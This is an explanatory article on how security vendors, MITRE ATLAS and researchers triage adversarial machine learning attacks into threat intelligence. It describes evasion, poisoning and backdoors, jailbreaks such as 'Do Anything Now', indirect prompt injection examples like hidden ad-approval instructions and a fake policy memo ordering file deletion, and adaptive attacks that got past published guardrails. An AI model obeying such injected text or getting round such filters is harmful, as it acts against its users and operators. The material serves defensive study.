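# How the security industry turns adversarial machine learning research into threat intelligence

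## Attack papers, threat intelligence and the people who connect them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Machine learning models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can tamper with the data or craft inputs that the model handles badly. Threat intelligence, an older field, is the collection and analysis of information about attackers, their methods and their targets to help defenders decide what to do. The two fields meet when someone has to choose which attacks from the research literature deserve defenders' time.

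That literature is large. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). No security team can read every paper, let alone defend against every attack, so someone has to triage the findings, or sort them by urgency.

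Attackers also use AI as a tool, which is a separate subject from adversarial machine learning, where the AI system is the target. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who automate malware production, send targeted phishing messages on a large scale and deceive victims with deepfakes. The two subjects can overlap. A criminal who asks a chatbot for a phishing email is using a tool, but if the chatbot refuses and the criminal finds a wording that gets past the refusal, that wording is an attack on the AI system, whatever happens to the email.

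### The main attacks

The NIST taxonomy is the nearest thing the field has to a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues define and number each kind of attack (evasion is NISTAML.022, prompt injection NISTAML.018). They group attacks by the attacker's goal: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, getting at private information or, with generative models only, using the system in ways its owner forbids. The team came from NIST, Northeastern University, the American and British government AI institutes and the security vendor Cisco. Cisco presents the numbered index as a convenient way to refer to the same attack from other documents.

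Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. In a well-known demonstration, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and caused a classifier to misread them. Many evasion attacks are gradient-based, meaning that the attacker uses the model's own derivatives to compute which change to an input will mislead it. Training relies on the same calculus. A developer works out how the model's error changes with each internal weight, then adjusts the weights to shrink the error. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how the error changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to make the error grow. The Fast Gradient Sign Method does this in one step:

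x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the model's error on it, and ε is a small number that sets how much each pixel's value may change. A later method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and brings the image back within the permitted range after each one.

Computing a gradient directly requires access to the model's internals. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to them, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box attackers can still estimate the gradient from the model's outputs for many slightly different inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft an attack, and try that attack on the real target. This often works because different models tend to make similar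 mistakes.

Poisoning means corrupting training or reference data so that a model later misbehaves. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. A subtler form of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

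Two further attacks take information out of a model. In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, the attacker reconstructs a model or some part of it by querying it. Researchers have used this approach to recover the width of commercial language models' internal representation and, up to some mathematical symmetries, one layer of their weights. That is a small part of a large model, but stolen internals can make white-box attacks possible. Training-data extraction recovers examples from a model's training data. With GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, researchers fed in many opening phrases, collected the continuations, and used a statistical test to pick out the passages that had been in the training set.

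A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The best-known examples are role-play prompts such as "Do Anything Now", in which the user tells the model to adopt a persona with no restrictions. The model's training to follow instructions then conflicts with its training to refuse. Other jailbreaks encode a request in a form such as base64, which a capable model can read but its safety training may never have covered.

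Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page. For example, an attacker might email instructions to someone whose email program has a built-in assistant, which reads the message and forwards some of the user's mail to the attacker. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. The victim of an indirect injection is often the model's user.

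Developers respond to jailbreaks and injections with further training and with guardrails, which are filters that block some of a model's inputs or outputs. Guardrails often rely on language models, and researchers have shown that attackers can fool them too.

### What an attack paper contains

A typical attack paper has a threat model, a target, a method and a result. The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that dominated research on images for years, in which the attacker may change an image's pixels directly but must stay within a distance ε of the original. Researchers measure how many of the altered images the model still classifies correctly. The restriction makes papers easier to compare, but it also builds in assumptions about access that a real attacker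 may not be able to meet or a real defender may not be able to enforce.

White-box threat models are common even though few outsiders see a commercial model's weights. Researchers usually justify this by arguing that a defence should withstand the worst case. The target may be a small model that the researchers trained, a model whose weights anyone can download, or a commercial service. The method is the procedure for producing the attack, described in enough detail for others to repeat it.

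The result is usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Tests define success differently. Some methods for finding jailbreaks search for inputs that make the model begin its answer with "Sure", on the theory that a model that starts that way will probably comply. Others have a second model judge whether the whole answer is harmful. An answer that opens with "Sure" and then gives useless advice passes the first test and may fail the second. A researcher who allows ten attempts at each request will also report a higher rate than one who allows a single attempt on the same model. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results across the field routinely can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods. A defender can't tell which attack to worry about just from a rate of 90 per cent in one paper and 40 per cent in another.

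### How threat intelligence works

Nearly all threat intelligence teams work in a cycle that military intelligence also uses, according to O'Reilly's *The Threat Intelligence Cycle*, though they disagree about the number of stages. Recorded Future's *What are the 6 Phases of the Threat Intelligence Lifecycle?* lists six: direction, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback.

An attack paper enters the threat intelligence cycle as raw material, at the collection stage. Suppose a bank runs an assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. In the first stage, direction, the bank's head of security sets a question, such as whether anyone is attacking assistants of this kind. Analysts then collect relevant research papers, vendors' reports, warnings from other banks and the assistant's own logs. In processing, they remove duplicates and put the rest into a usable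 form. In analysis, they weigh the items against each other and reach a judgement. They pass the judgement to the engineers who run the assistant, and the engineers' feedback shapes the next round of questions.

Threat intelligence takes several forms, and some of it describes how attackers behave. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes tactics, which describe an attacker's behaviour broadly, from techniques, which are more detailed, and procedures, which are the most detailed. A catalogue of attacks gives each technique a name and an identifier so that analysts can be sure they mean the same thing.

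Other intelligence consists of indicators of compromise, which are observable traces of an attack, such as a network address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Some of these already come from AI systems. Krawczyk and colleagues list the hashes of malicious model files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, along with a network address that investigators at the security firm ReversingLabs linked to them.

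Indicators are easy to share and quick to use, but they become outdated. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) explains this with a "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Hashes are at the bottom, because any small change to a file gives it a new one. Network addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace. Techniques are at the top, since an attacker who abandons one may have to plan the whole operation again. Techniques stay useful for longer but are less precise than hashes, because a hash identifies exactly one file, while a technique takes effort to recognise and can resemble innocent activity.

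A signature is a fixed pattern used to detect a known attack. Analysts often write signatures as rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for given strings or byte sequences and reports a match when the rule's conditions are met. Signatures work well for malicious files but less well for jailbreaks, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

Public vulnerability records are another part of the system. A flaw found in a particular product may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, is CVE-2021-44228. Many records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Analysts calculate the base score from factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what privileges the attack requires and how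 much damage it does. Log4Shell scored 10. The base score doesn't account for how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw. Weaknesses in AI models don't fit these records well, and Krawczyk and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for them.

### Possible attacks and likely ones

Researchers who write attack papers want to know whether an attack is possible. A success under the stated threat model shows that it is, whether or not any criminal would use it. A bank's analysts want to know whether someone will use it against the bank and what to do about it. Johnson and colleagues advise an organisation to check three things before it acts on threat information: that the information is correct, that the threat is relevant to the organisation, and that it understands the risks of both acting and doing nothing. A good paper helps with the first check but can do little for the other two, because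 its authors know nothing about the reader's systems.

The attacks on face recognition described in research papers can be very different from the ones fraudsters are caught using. Researchers have printed patterned spectacle frames that make a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for somebody else. Such frames would have been useful to fraudsters trying to claim unemployment benefits in other people's names during the pandemic. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that people used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of someone else. ID.me could count only the attempts it noticed, so its total would leave out a subtler attack that worked. Even so, an agency that could afford only one defence had good reason to start with the masks and photographs.

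Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reached a similar view. They had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and judged that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than the carefully computed ones in the literature, and just as hard to stop. Part of the reason is what security engineers call the work factor, the effort and resources an attack requires. An attacker who has an easy method has little reason to use a harder one. However, the paper dates from 2020, before assistants built on language models were in wide use. An indirect prompt injection can be a sentence of plain English in an email and takes almost no effort to try, so a possible attack of this kind may be much more likely to occur than one that must be carefully computed.

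Relevance also depends on what the defender runs. A bank has no reason to worry about stickers on road signs, but prompt injection becomes a concern as soon as it connects a language model to its customers' email. The bank can reasonably prepare for prompt injection before anyone has attacked a bank that way. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't address how to make such choices.

### Who decides, and how they differ

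Several groups connect adversarial machine learning research with threat intelligence. Security vendors sell products that detect and block attacks, and employ researchers who follow the literature and publish their own findings. The non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security practitioners, publishes lists of the most serious risks in AI applications. Many companies that build or deploy AI also have a red team, which attacks the company's own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

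Each group has its own view of when defenders should act on a published finding. Vendors tend to treat a published attack as an early warning and start work on a defence before there are victims. MITRE records each technique with the evidence behind it and leaves readers to judge. OWASP asks practitioners to rank the risks, then checks the ranking against incidents. In-house red teams look at whether the attack works on their company's own product. Sceptics, including some academic researchers, discount any attack if there is an easier way to reach the same goal. Much of the disagreement is over three questions: whether attackers use what researchers publish, whether attackers of deployed systems have the access and knowledge that academics assume, and how much of a finding is lost when someone turns a paper into a catalogue entry, a score or a detection rule.

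## Security vendors: treat a published attack as an early warning

Security vendors assume that some attacks will always get through. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how Cisco defends its customers' language models. They write that every detection system they know of can be bypassed under some conditions, and that nobody has a method that stops adversarial attacks with certainty. They compare this to antivirus software, which has never stopped all malware. Antivirus companies collect new samples, write detections for them and send these to customers, and much of the product's value depends on how fast they do this.

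On this view, a vendor aims to block a new method before it becomes widely available to unskilled attackers. It gains little by putting all its effort into building the best possible filter once, because people start looking for ways around a filter as soon as it is released. A published attack gives early warning because defenders can read the paper on the same day as attackers, but a vendor that waits for the first victims loses that time.

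Vendors also have a technical reason to hurry. Most modern guardrails are machine learning models trained on examples of attacks and of harmless messages. They handle rewording better than fixed patterns do, but they often misjudge inputs that differ from their training examples, as new kinds of attack do. Making the filter stricter is rarely an option, because attacks are so rare that even a low error rate produces many false alarms for each attack caught. Suppose an assistant receives a million messages a day, 100 of which are attacks. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages would block about 10,000 of them to catch at most 100 attacks. Even at 0.01 per cent, false alarms would be about as common as attacks. The vendor therefore has to choose a setting that lets some attacks through, and it needs a faster way to cover a new method than retraining the model.

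### From a paper to an analyst's queue

Cisco's process starts every night with software that gathers the previous 24 hours' papers from three sections of the preprint server arXiv (artificial intelligence, cryptography and security, and computation and language), along with posts from security blogs, vulnerability databases and other threat intelligence companies. Analysts can add items by hand, and Cisco's own researchers contribute findings. The software removes duplicates, then extracts and summarises the text.

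It then compares each item with a list of what Cisco most wants to know about, which intelligence analysts call priority intelligence requirements. The list covers particular models, applications and attack methods, each with a priority score. A leading language model scores high because attackers would gain more by compromising it. Indirect prompt injection scores high because attackers use it often and it could do a lot of harm. Cisco reviews the scores regularly and can add temporary priorities that last 30, 60 or 90 days.

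The categories come from Cisco's taxonomy, which maps each threat to entries in MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sets out a later version with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The taxonomy doesn't count individual procedures, because there are too many and they change too quickly.

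Items that score above a threshold go into a queue for analysts. The rest go into an archive, and no analyst looks at them unless someone adds them to the queue by hand.

### The scoring formula

Swanda and colleagues give the formula for the priority score, P:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

- T is the average priority score of the attack methods that the item describes. A method that isn't on Cisco's list gets the lowest score.
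- M is the average priority score of the models or applications affected.
- S is the credibility of the source.
- E is the ease of implementation. It combines how susceptible models are to the attack, whether a signature could detect it, and whether data or code for reproducing it is available.

The written definition of T also mentions models, but in the explanation that follows, T is the score for attack methods alone. The weights add up to 3, so P is a weighted average. In the paper, P ranges from 0 to 5, which implies the same range for each term.

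The scores in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented item | T | M | S | E | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy indirect prompt injection, from arXiv | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| The same attack, from a more trusted source | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Easy attack by an unlisted method, from arXiv | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.83 |

For the injection from arXiv, the score is (5 + 2 + 1 + 2.5) / 3 = 3.5. When a more trusted source describes the same attack, the score rises by a full point, although the attack is no more dangerous. This happens because S has the same weight as T. Swanda and colleagues call the attack method the primary factor and explain why M and E count for half, but they don't explain why credibility counts in full.

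The stated reason for arXiv's low credibility score is that its papers haven't been peer reviewed and are sometimes theoretical. The precaution is sensible, since a mistaken paper wastes an analyst's time, but it penalizes the source where researchers often post attacks first. With S at 1, a paper with top marks on everything else can score no more than 3.67. The same attack would score higher once a trusted security blog wrote about it, but by then the vendor would have lost some of its head start.

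An unlisted method scores much lower, at 1.83 in the example, although it is as easy to carry out as the prompt injection and affects equally important models. It would reach only 3.33 even if the most credible source reported it and it scored 5 for both M and E. Cisco hasn't published its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether such an item would reach an analyst. How many new attacks score this low depends largely on how broad the list's entries are. A new variety of indirect prompt injection still counts as indirect prompt injection and gets a high T, but an attack that fits no existing entry gets a low one. Catching such attacks should be a priority for an early-warning system. Analysts can add one by hand or revise the list, but only after somebody notices it.

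Analysts see the attack success rate in the queue and in the report on each attack, but it isn't part of the formula, so it doesn't affect the order. That is probably wise, because papers define success so differently. The E term is harder to defend as a measure of danger. Public code does make an attack easier for criminals to use, but whether a signature can detect the attack has no bearing on how much harm it could do. Other things being equal, an attack that no fixed pattern can catch gets a lower score, although it may be harder to stop. P is better understood as a guide to which attacks are worth an analyst's time next than as a measure of risk or severity, which is how Swanda and colleagues describe it.

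### Reports, signatures and training data

When an analyst takes an item from the queue, a language model drafts a report on it. The draft summarises the attack, explains how it works and gives an example. It also lists the affected models and the reported success rates, describes the skills and resources an attacker would need, and suggests ways to detect the attack. The analyst checks the draft against the original paper, considers which harmless messages a new rule might block, and searches earlier reports to see whether existing protection already covers the attack. The finished report goes into an internal library for Cisco's security, engineering and product teams, separate from the roundups of AI threats that Cisco publishes.

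The quickest form of protection is a signature. Software picks out distinctive patterns in the attack, and a person writes a YARA rule to match them. A rule can combine exact phrases with regular expressions, which allow for some variation, and can require several to appear together. For example, a jailbreak template might tell the model it is in "calibration mode" and ask for two answers, one of them labelled "unfiltered". A rule that looked only for "calibration mode" would also block someone asking about a printer's calibration mode. A rule that required both phrases would rarely block harmless messages, but an attacker could evade it by writing "testing mode" instead. The analyst could add that phrase and other synonyms, but each addition makes the rule more likely to block a harmless message.

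Cisco tests a new rule in stages before it reaches all customers. Engineers first run the updated signatures over every prompt in the company's database and compare the matches with those from the previous set. They then rerun a large collection of prompts through the complete guardrail, including its machine learning models. Because those models haven't changed, the system can reuse their stored scores, which saves time and computation. Finally, Cisco releases the rule to customers gradually. It can also run the new version in shadow mode, where the guardrail evaluates real traffic without blocking anything. Older versions stay available, so engineers can switch back immediately if something goes wrong.

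Security companies have good reason to be careful with updates. Swanda and colleagues cite past updates that broke customers' systems, including CrowdStrike's faulty Windows update in July 2024. Signatures are relatively safe to release because engineers can list exactly which stored prompts a new signature would block, whereas retraining a model may change how it classifies messages that nobody had considered.

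While the signature provides temporary protection, Cisco prepares training data for a more general defence. A program rewrites each of a collection of harmful requests using the new attack method. It can also generate conversations that lead up to the request gradually. Analysts add each new method as a plug-in, so a thousand requests and twenty methods would produce 20,000 examples before anyone had attacked a customer. A model trained on them may recognise variations that the signature misses.

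Labelling this data is harder than producing it. If human or automated labellers wrongly mark harmless prompts as attacks more often than the filter is allowed to, engineers can't tell whether the filter meets its target. Cisco therefore combines labels from several language models with signature matches, the original data's labels, and human review. Reviewers concentrate on borderline cases and on messages that the guardrail flagged in customers' traffic.

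A retrained model then goes through a longer release process than a signature does. Engineers run it beside the current version on selected prompts, and the threat intelligence team and the model's owners study the differences. They write signatures to correct any systematic errors, run the new version in shadow mode, and move customers over gradually. This takes several days to weeks.

That is the only timing in the paper. Swanda and colleagues write that use by businesses has validated the system's effectiveness and that Cisco tracks detections and false positives in real time, but they report no detection rate, false-positive rate or response time. The argument for the system is speed, so the most important missing number is the time between an attack's publication and a customer's protection. The design looks sensible, but nobody outside Cisco can tell from the paper whether it is fast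 enough.

### How two other vendors choose

Much of the work published by HiddenLayer, an AI security company, classifies attacks. In *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) argue that ATLAS and OWASP are right to list prompt injection as a risk but describe it too broadly to help someone building a filter. Their taxonomy supplements those catalogues by dividing prompt attacks into narrower techniques, such as refusal suppression, in which the attacker forbids the model to use the words it would normally use to refuse. A company can measure which techniques work best against its model and then adjust its filters for a whole group of prompts at once.

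HiddenLayer favours techniques from real systems, credible research and repeatable testing over purely hypothetical attacks when deciding what belongs in the taxonomy. A good paper can therefore be enough to get a technique listed, even if no criminal has ever used it. A minor rewording of a known prompt doesn't qualify as a new technique.

HiddenLayer also removes techniques from its taxonomy. In *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, Lu (2026) dropped zero-shot prompting because it overlapped with ordinary use of a language model, and folded several other techniques into broader entries. He argues that a list of every possible trick would be too noisy to help defenders. He added refusal hijacking, in which the attacker asks the model for a polite refusal that follows a template whose blanks call for the forbidden information. HiddenLayer uses the taxonomy in its commercial work. According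 to the company's *About the APE Taxonomy*, it lets an alert name the kind of manipulation and its probable purpose instead of reporting only "prompt injection", and the company's red team uses it to plan tests.

Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, also starts from attacker activity that its products detect. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the company's threat research group, Unit 42, examined web pages containing hidden instructions for AI systems. The researchers found 22 techniques for building such instructions and rated each attack's severity by the attacker's goal. Making an assistant produce nonsense was low severity, steering a recruitment tool towards a candidate was medium, fraud was high, and destroying data was critical.

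One page in the high category advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the ad to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had worked on a deployed ad reviewer. It rated attacks by the harm they would do if they succeeded, because it had little information about which methods of building the instructions had worked.

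HiddenLayer is more cautious about intent. Lu notes that defenders can observe a prompt and the model's response but can only infer what the attacker wanted, and that the same technique can serve many purposes. HiddenLayer's analysts therefore record the technique first and add the objective only if the context supports it. The difference matters less for the pages Unit 42 studied, because an attacker who hides instructions for an AI reviewer to approve an advertisement has an obvious purpose. But someone who only tells a model to ignore its previous instructions could be starting a fraud or running a harmless experiment, so the prompt is hard to place on a scale based on intent.

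Palo Alto Networks also sells automated red teaming. Its *New Features* (2025) describes a tool that sends a library of attacks to a customer's AI system and scores the system's risk from 0 to 100. The company says the research behind the tool's techniques came from its own Unit 42 and from Huntr, a community of more than 19,000 people who look for flaws in AI software. Another vendor, CalypsoAI, has automated the selection of attacks. Its AI agent looks for new attack methods, tries prompts on real models and puts the most effective prompts into a monthly pack that customers use to test their systems. This gives CalypsoAI direct evidence that a prompt works on some model, whereas Cisco's formula uses a susceptibility score, but neither approach shows whether criminals will use the attack.

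### Filters against attackers who adapt

The most serious technical objection is that filters tuned to published attacks may fail as soon as an attacker changes the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, complained that developers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that isn't tailored to the defence. Real attackers can see when an attempt has failed and try something else.

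The team's automated attacks worked in the same way. A program proposed prompts, scored them against the defended system and used the most promising ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the best prompts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model itself, rewarding it when its prompts came closer to success. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. Together, these attacks got past all 12 defences, and past most of them in the great majority of attempts. The developers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

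Four of the defences were filters of the kind that vendors sell or give away: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three were classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, much like the data that Cisco generates; Model Armor's design is proprietary. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. One claimed that under a new company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to log the change by deleting a particular file. A filter that sees only this text has little basis for flagging it, and one strict enough to block it would also block many real messages. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters didn't solve the problem.

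These results raise doubts about both of Cisco's main protections. A signature recognises the published form of an attack, while generated training data teaches a model the published method and variations on it. An attacker who expects a filter will try to find an attack that neither covers. Three of the other defences in the study trained the language model itself to resist known attacks, and they failed in a similar way. Earlier work on image classifiers had more success when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout its training, but the protection covered only the kinds of attack used.

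Vendors can reasonably reply that if most attackers copy prompts from the internet, a filter that recognises those prompts is worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They also assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and gave their automated attack on the filters the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Someone attacking a commercial product may see only whether a message got through. But people in the competition also succeeded with limited information about the system they were attacking, which weakens the vendors' case.

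Cisco can also argue that its system never depended on any single filter withstanding attack. Swanda and colleagues cite research in which attackers bypassed prominent guardrails up to 100 per cent of the time by inserting special characters. They expect bypasses and promise to respond quickly. Nasr and colleagues tested defences that stayed the same while the attackers improved their attacks, so their experiment doesn't measure how well a filter works when its owner keeps updating it. Cisco's paper can't show this either, because it doesn't report how long an update takes to reach customers.

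To respond quickly, the vendor also has to find out about the bypass. An attacker who buys the product, or downloads a similar filter, can practise in private until the attack is ready. If the finished attack looks like an office memo, it may not trigger an alert. Cisco's analysts review attacks that the guardrail missed, but only after somebody has recognised them as attacks. The vendors' approach is therefore much more convincing for attacks that people copy than for attacks that a determined attacker adapts to one target.

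Customers who worry about determined attackers need to limit the damage a misled model can do, for instance by stopping an email assistant from deleting files. Swanda and colleagues mention CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that applies older principles of software security to language models. Cisco has since released Quarry, an open-source project for attacks on AI agents. Cisco says these attacks unfold over many ordinary, permitted steps that most current defences weren't built to connect. A filter that checks each message separately may not flag any of those steps.

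### Vendors who judge the threats they sell against

Vendors also have a conflict of interest, since they decide how serious a threat is and then sell protection against it. In *Fooling AI Agents*, a list of Palo Alto Networks products directly follows the summary of the threat. In an earlier article, Unit 42 warns that a guardrail left alone for just a few months may already have significant vulnerabilities. The warning may well be true, but it also gives customers a reason to keep paying for updates. *Inside HiddenLayer's Research Team* (Pearcy, 2025) lists the company's vulnerability discoveries and patents on the same page as its claim to have the industry's largest AI security research team. OWASP's reliance on sponsors raises a related concern.

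Cisco's comparison of its taxonomy with rival frameworks is another example. Chang and colleagues rate several frameworks on seven points, such as whether they cover harmful content and supply chain attacks. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven, while MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP get one each. The individual ratings may be fair, but Cisco chose the seven points, and they closely match the goals it had set for its own framework.

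A paper on ransomware shows how badly a threat assessment can go wrong. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI was behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors were researchers at MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. The paper concerns criminals who use AI as a tool, not attacks on AI systems, but the same problem arises whenever a security vendor measures a threat it sells protection against.

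The researchers calculated the figure from records of 2,811 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024. They decided which criminal groups used AI, then counted every incident linked to those groups, whether or not there was any sign of AI in that attack. This gave them 2,272 incidents, or 80.83 per cent. The paper names eight groups, whose totals add up to exactly 2,272, so the result depended on eight yes-or-no judgements. LockBit accounted for 815 of the incidents. If the researchers had decided that LockBit didn't use AI, the share would have fallen to 52 per cent.

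Even if all eight judgements had been right, the count would have shown only that most of the attacks came from groups that had used AI for something. It would have included every attack by a gang that had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note. Siegel and colleagues still wrote in their summary that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". They also described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both were conventional malware from 2017 that spread automatically without AI.

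The claim went largely unchecked as it spread. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote on a security news site that the statistic wasn't theoretical and came from comprehensive real-world data (*When Ransomware Meets AI*, 2025). That November, TechRadar reported that criticism from security researchers had forced MIT Sloan to withdraw the paper (*Well, that is awkward*, 2025). Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who monitors many of the groups, said the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that this wasn't true. Siegel replied that the main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Techzine reported that MIT planned a revised version.

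The paper recommended AI-based management of cyber risk, which is close to what Safe Security sells. This doesn't prove that the company's commercial interests caused the mistake. Half the authors were academics, who also benefit from striking results. The paper contained the error even though MIT was involved and had its name on the cover.

Vendors can answer that they see attacks nobody else can. Their products inspect customers' traffic, so ignoring what vendors report would discard some of the best evidence available. Some vendors are also careful about what they claim. Unit 42 said it knew of no confirmed success for the advertising attack, and Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* criticises both unverified claims about AI threats and the habit of dismissing them. Disclosing the method also helps. Critics could see what was wrong with the ransomware figure because the paper explained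 how it was reached, and they can examine Cisco's formula in the same way.

Commercial pressure can even make vendors more cautious about what they block. Customers complain and may leave when a rule stops their legitimate messages, which is why Cisco tests its signatures on so many stored prompts. An exaggerated warning in a report has no such immediate consequences. The ransomware paper, for example, had been out for about half a year before outside researchers forced its withdrawal.

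## MITRE ATLAS: record each technique with the evidence behind it

The people who maintain MITRE ATLAS give every technique for attacking AI systems a name, a number and a description that all defenders can use. Vendors have to decide quickly which attacks to block, but the ATLAS maintainers work more slowly and leave readers to decide what to act on. The catalogue can include laboratory results alongside real crimes, provided readers can tell which are which.

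Part of the case for a shared catalogue came from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people who built machine learning systems and people responsible for security at 28 organisations. Twenty-five of the organisations said they didn't have the right tools to protect these systems. Poisoning worried them most, and the researchers thought this might be because Microsoft's chatbot Tay was so well known. The sample was small, but the answers suggested that research on attacks had hardly reached the people who would have to deal with them.

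In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors from companies and universities released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attack techniques. It followed the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older and larger catalogue of hacker behaviour, which most security teams already knew. *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, illustrates the benefit of a shared catalogue with the example of an attacker who copies a fraud-detection model by querying it. Companies that suffer this attack can all report the same numbered technique and look up the same defences, instead of each describing it in their own words.

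MITRE (2021) relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. The catalogue had 66 techniques by September 2025 and 101 by May 2026, according to AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a third-party summary of MITRE's data. MITRE added about as many techniques in those eight months as in the previous four years. Many of the new ones are for AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

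### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Version 2026.07 of the project's main data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them, including reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration (getting stolen data out), have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways to reach a model, from using a product that contains it to obtaining a complete copy. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

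Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) is a sub-technique of Exfiltration via AI Inference API. The entry describes how an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries, collecting the answers and training a new model on them. It also lists the dates when MITRE created and last changed the entry, the kinds of AI the sub-technique applies to, and a label for the strength of the evidence.

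Mitigations are defences, and each links to the techniques it counters. For example, limiting the number of queries a company accepts from one user makes copying a model slower. Case studies break an attack or a test into steps and match each step to a technique. Since October 2021, the page for each technique has also shown examples from the case studies (MITRE, 2021), so readers can look up the case studies that involve a technique as well as the techniques in a case study.

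Some entries describe how attackers use published research. One covers searching for papers and code about the kind of model a victim uses. Another covers obtaining software that academics wrote for experiments, such as CleverHans and Foolbox.

### How a paper becomes a case study

One of the case studies MITRE added in October 2021, Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps, describes the research in *DeepPayload* (2021), by Li, Hua and colleagues. Many phone apps contain a complete model so that the phone can recognise a face or a banknote without contacting a server. Anyone who downloads the app therefore also has the model.

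The researchers took models out of Android apps and attached a small extra network to them. When a trigger object appears in front of the camera, the extra network overrides the original model and outputs the attacker's answer. The attack requires neither the original training data nor retraining the model. They identified 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, including apps for face authentication, parental control and cash recognition.

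The table shows how the main steps correspond to ATLAS techniques, with the evidence label that each technique has in the July 2026 data.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Evidence label |
|---|---|---|
| Search Google Play for apps that contain models | Search Application Repositories | Demonstrated |
| Take the models out of the apps | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models | Demonstrated |
| Attach the extra network | Modify AI Model Architecture | Demonstrated |
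| Check that the app runs and the trigger works | Verify Attack | Demonstrated |
| Get the altered app onto victims' phones | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Realized |
| Put the trigger in front of the camera | Physical Environment Access | Demonstrated |
| Make the app give the wrong answer | Evade AI Model | Realized |

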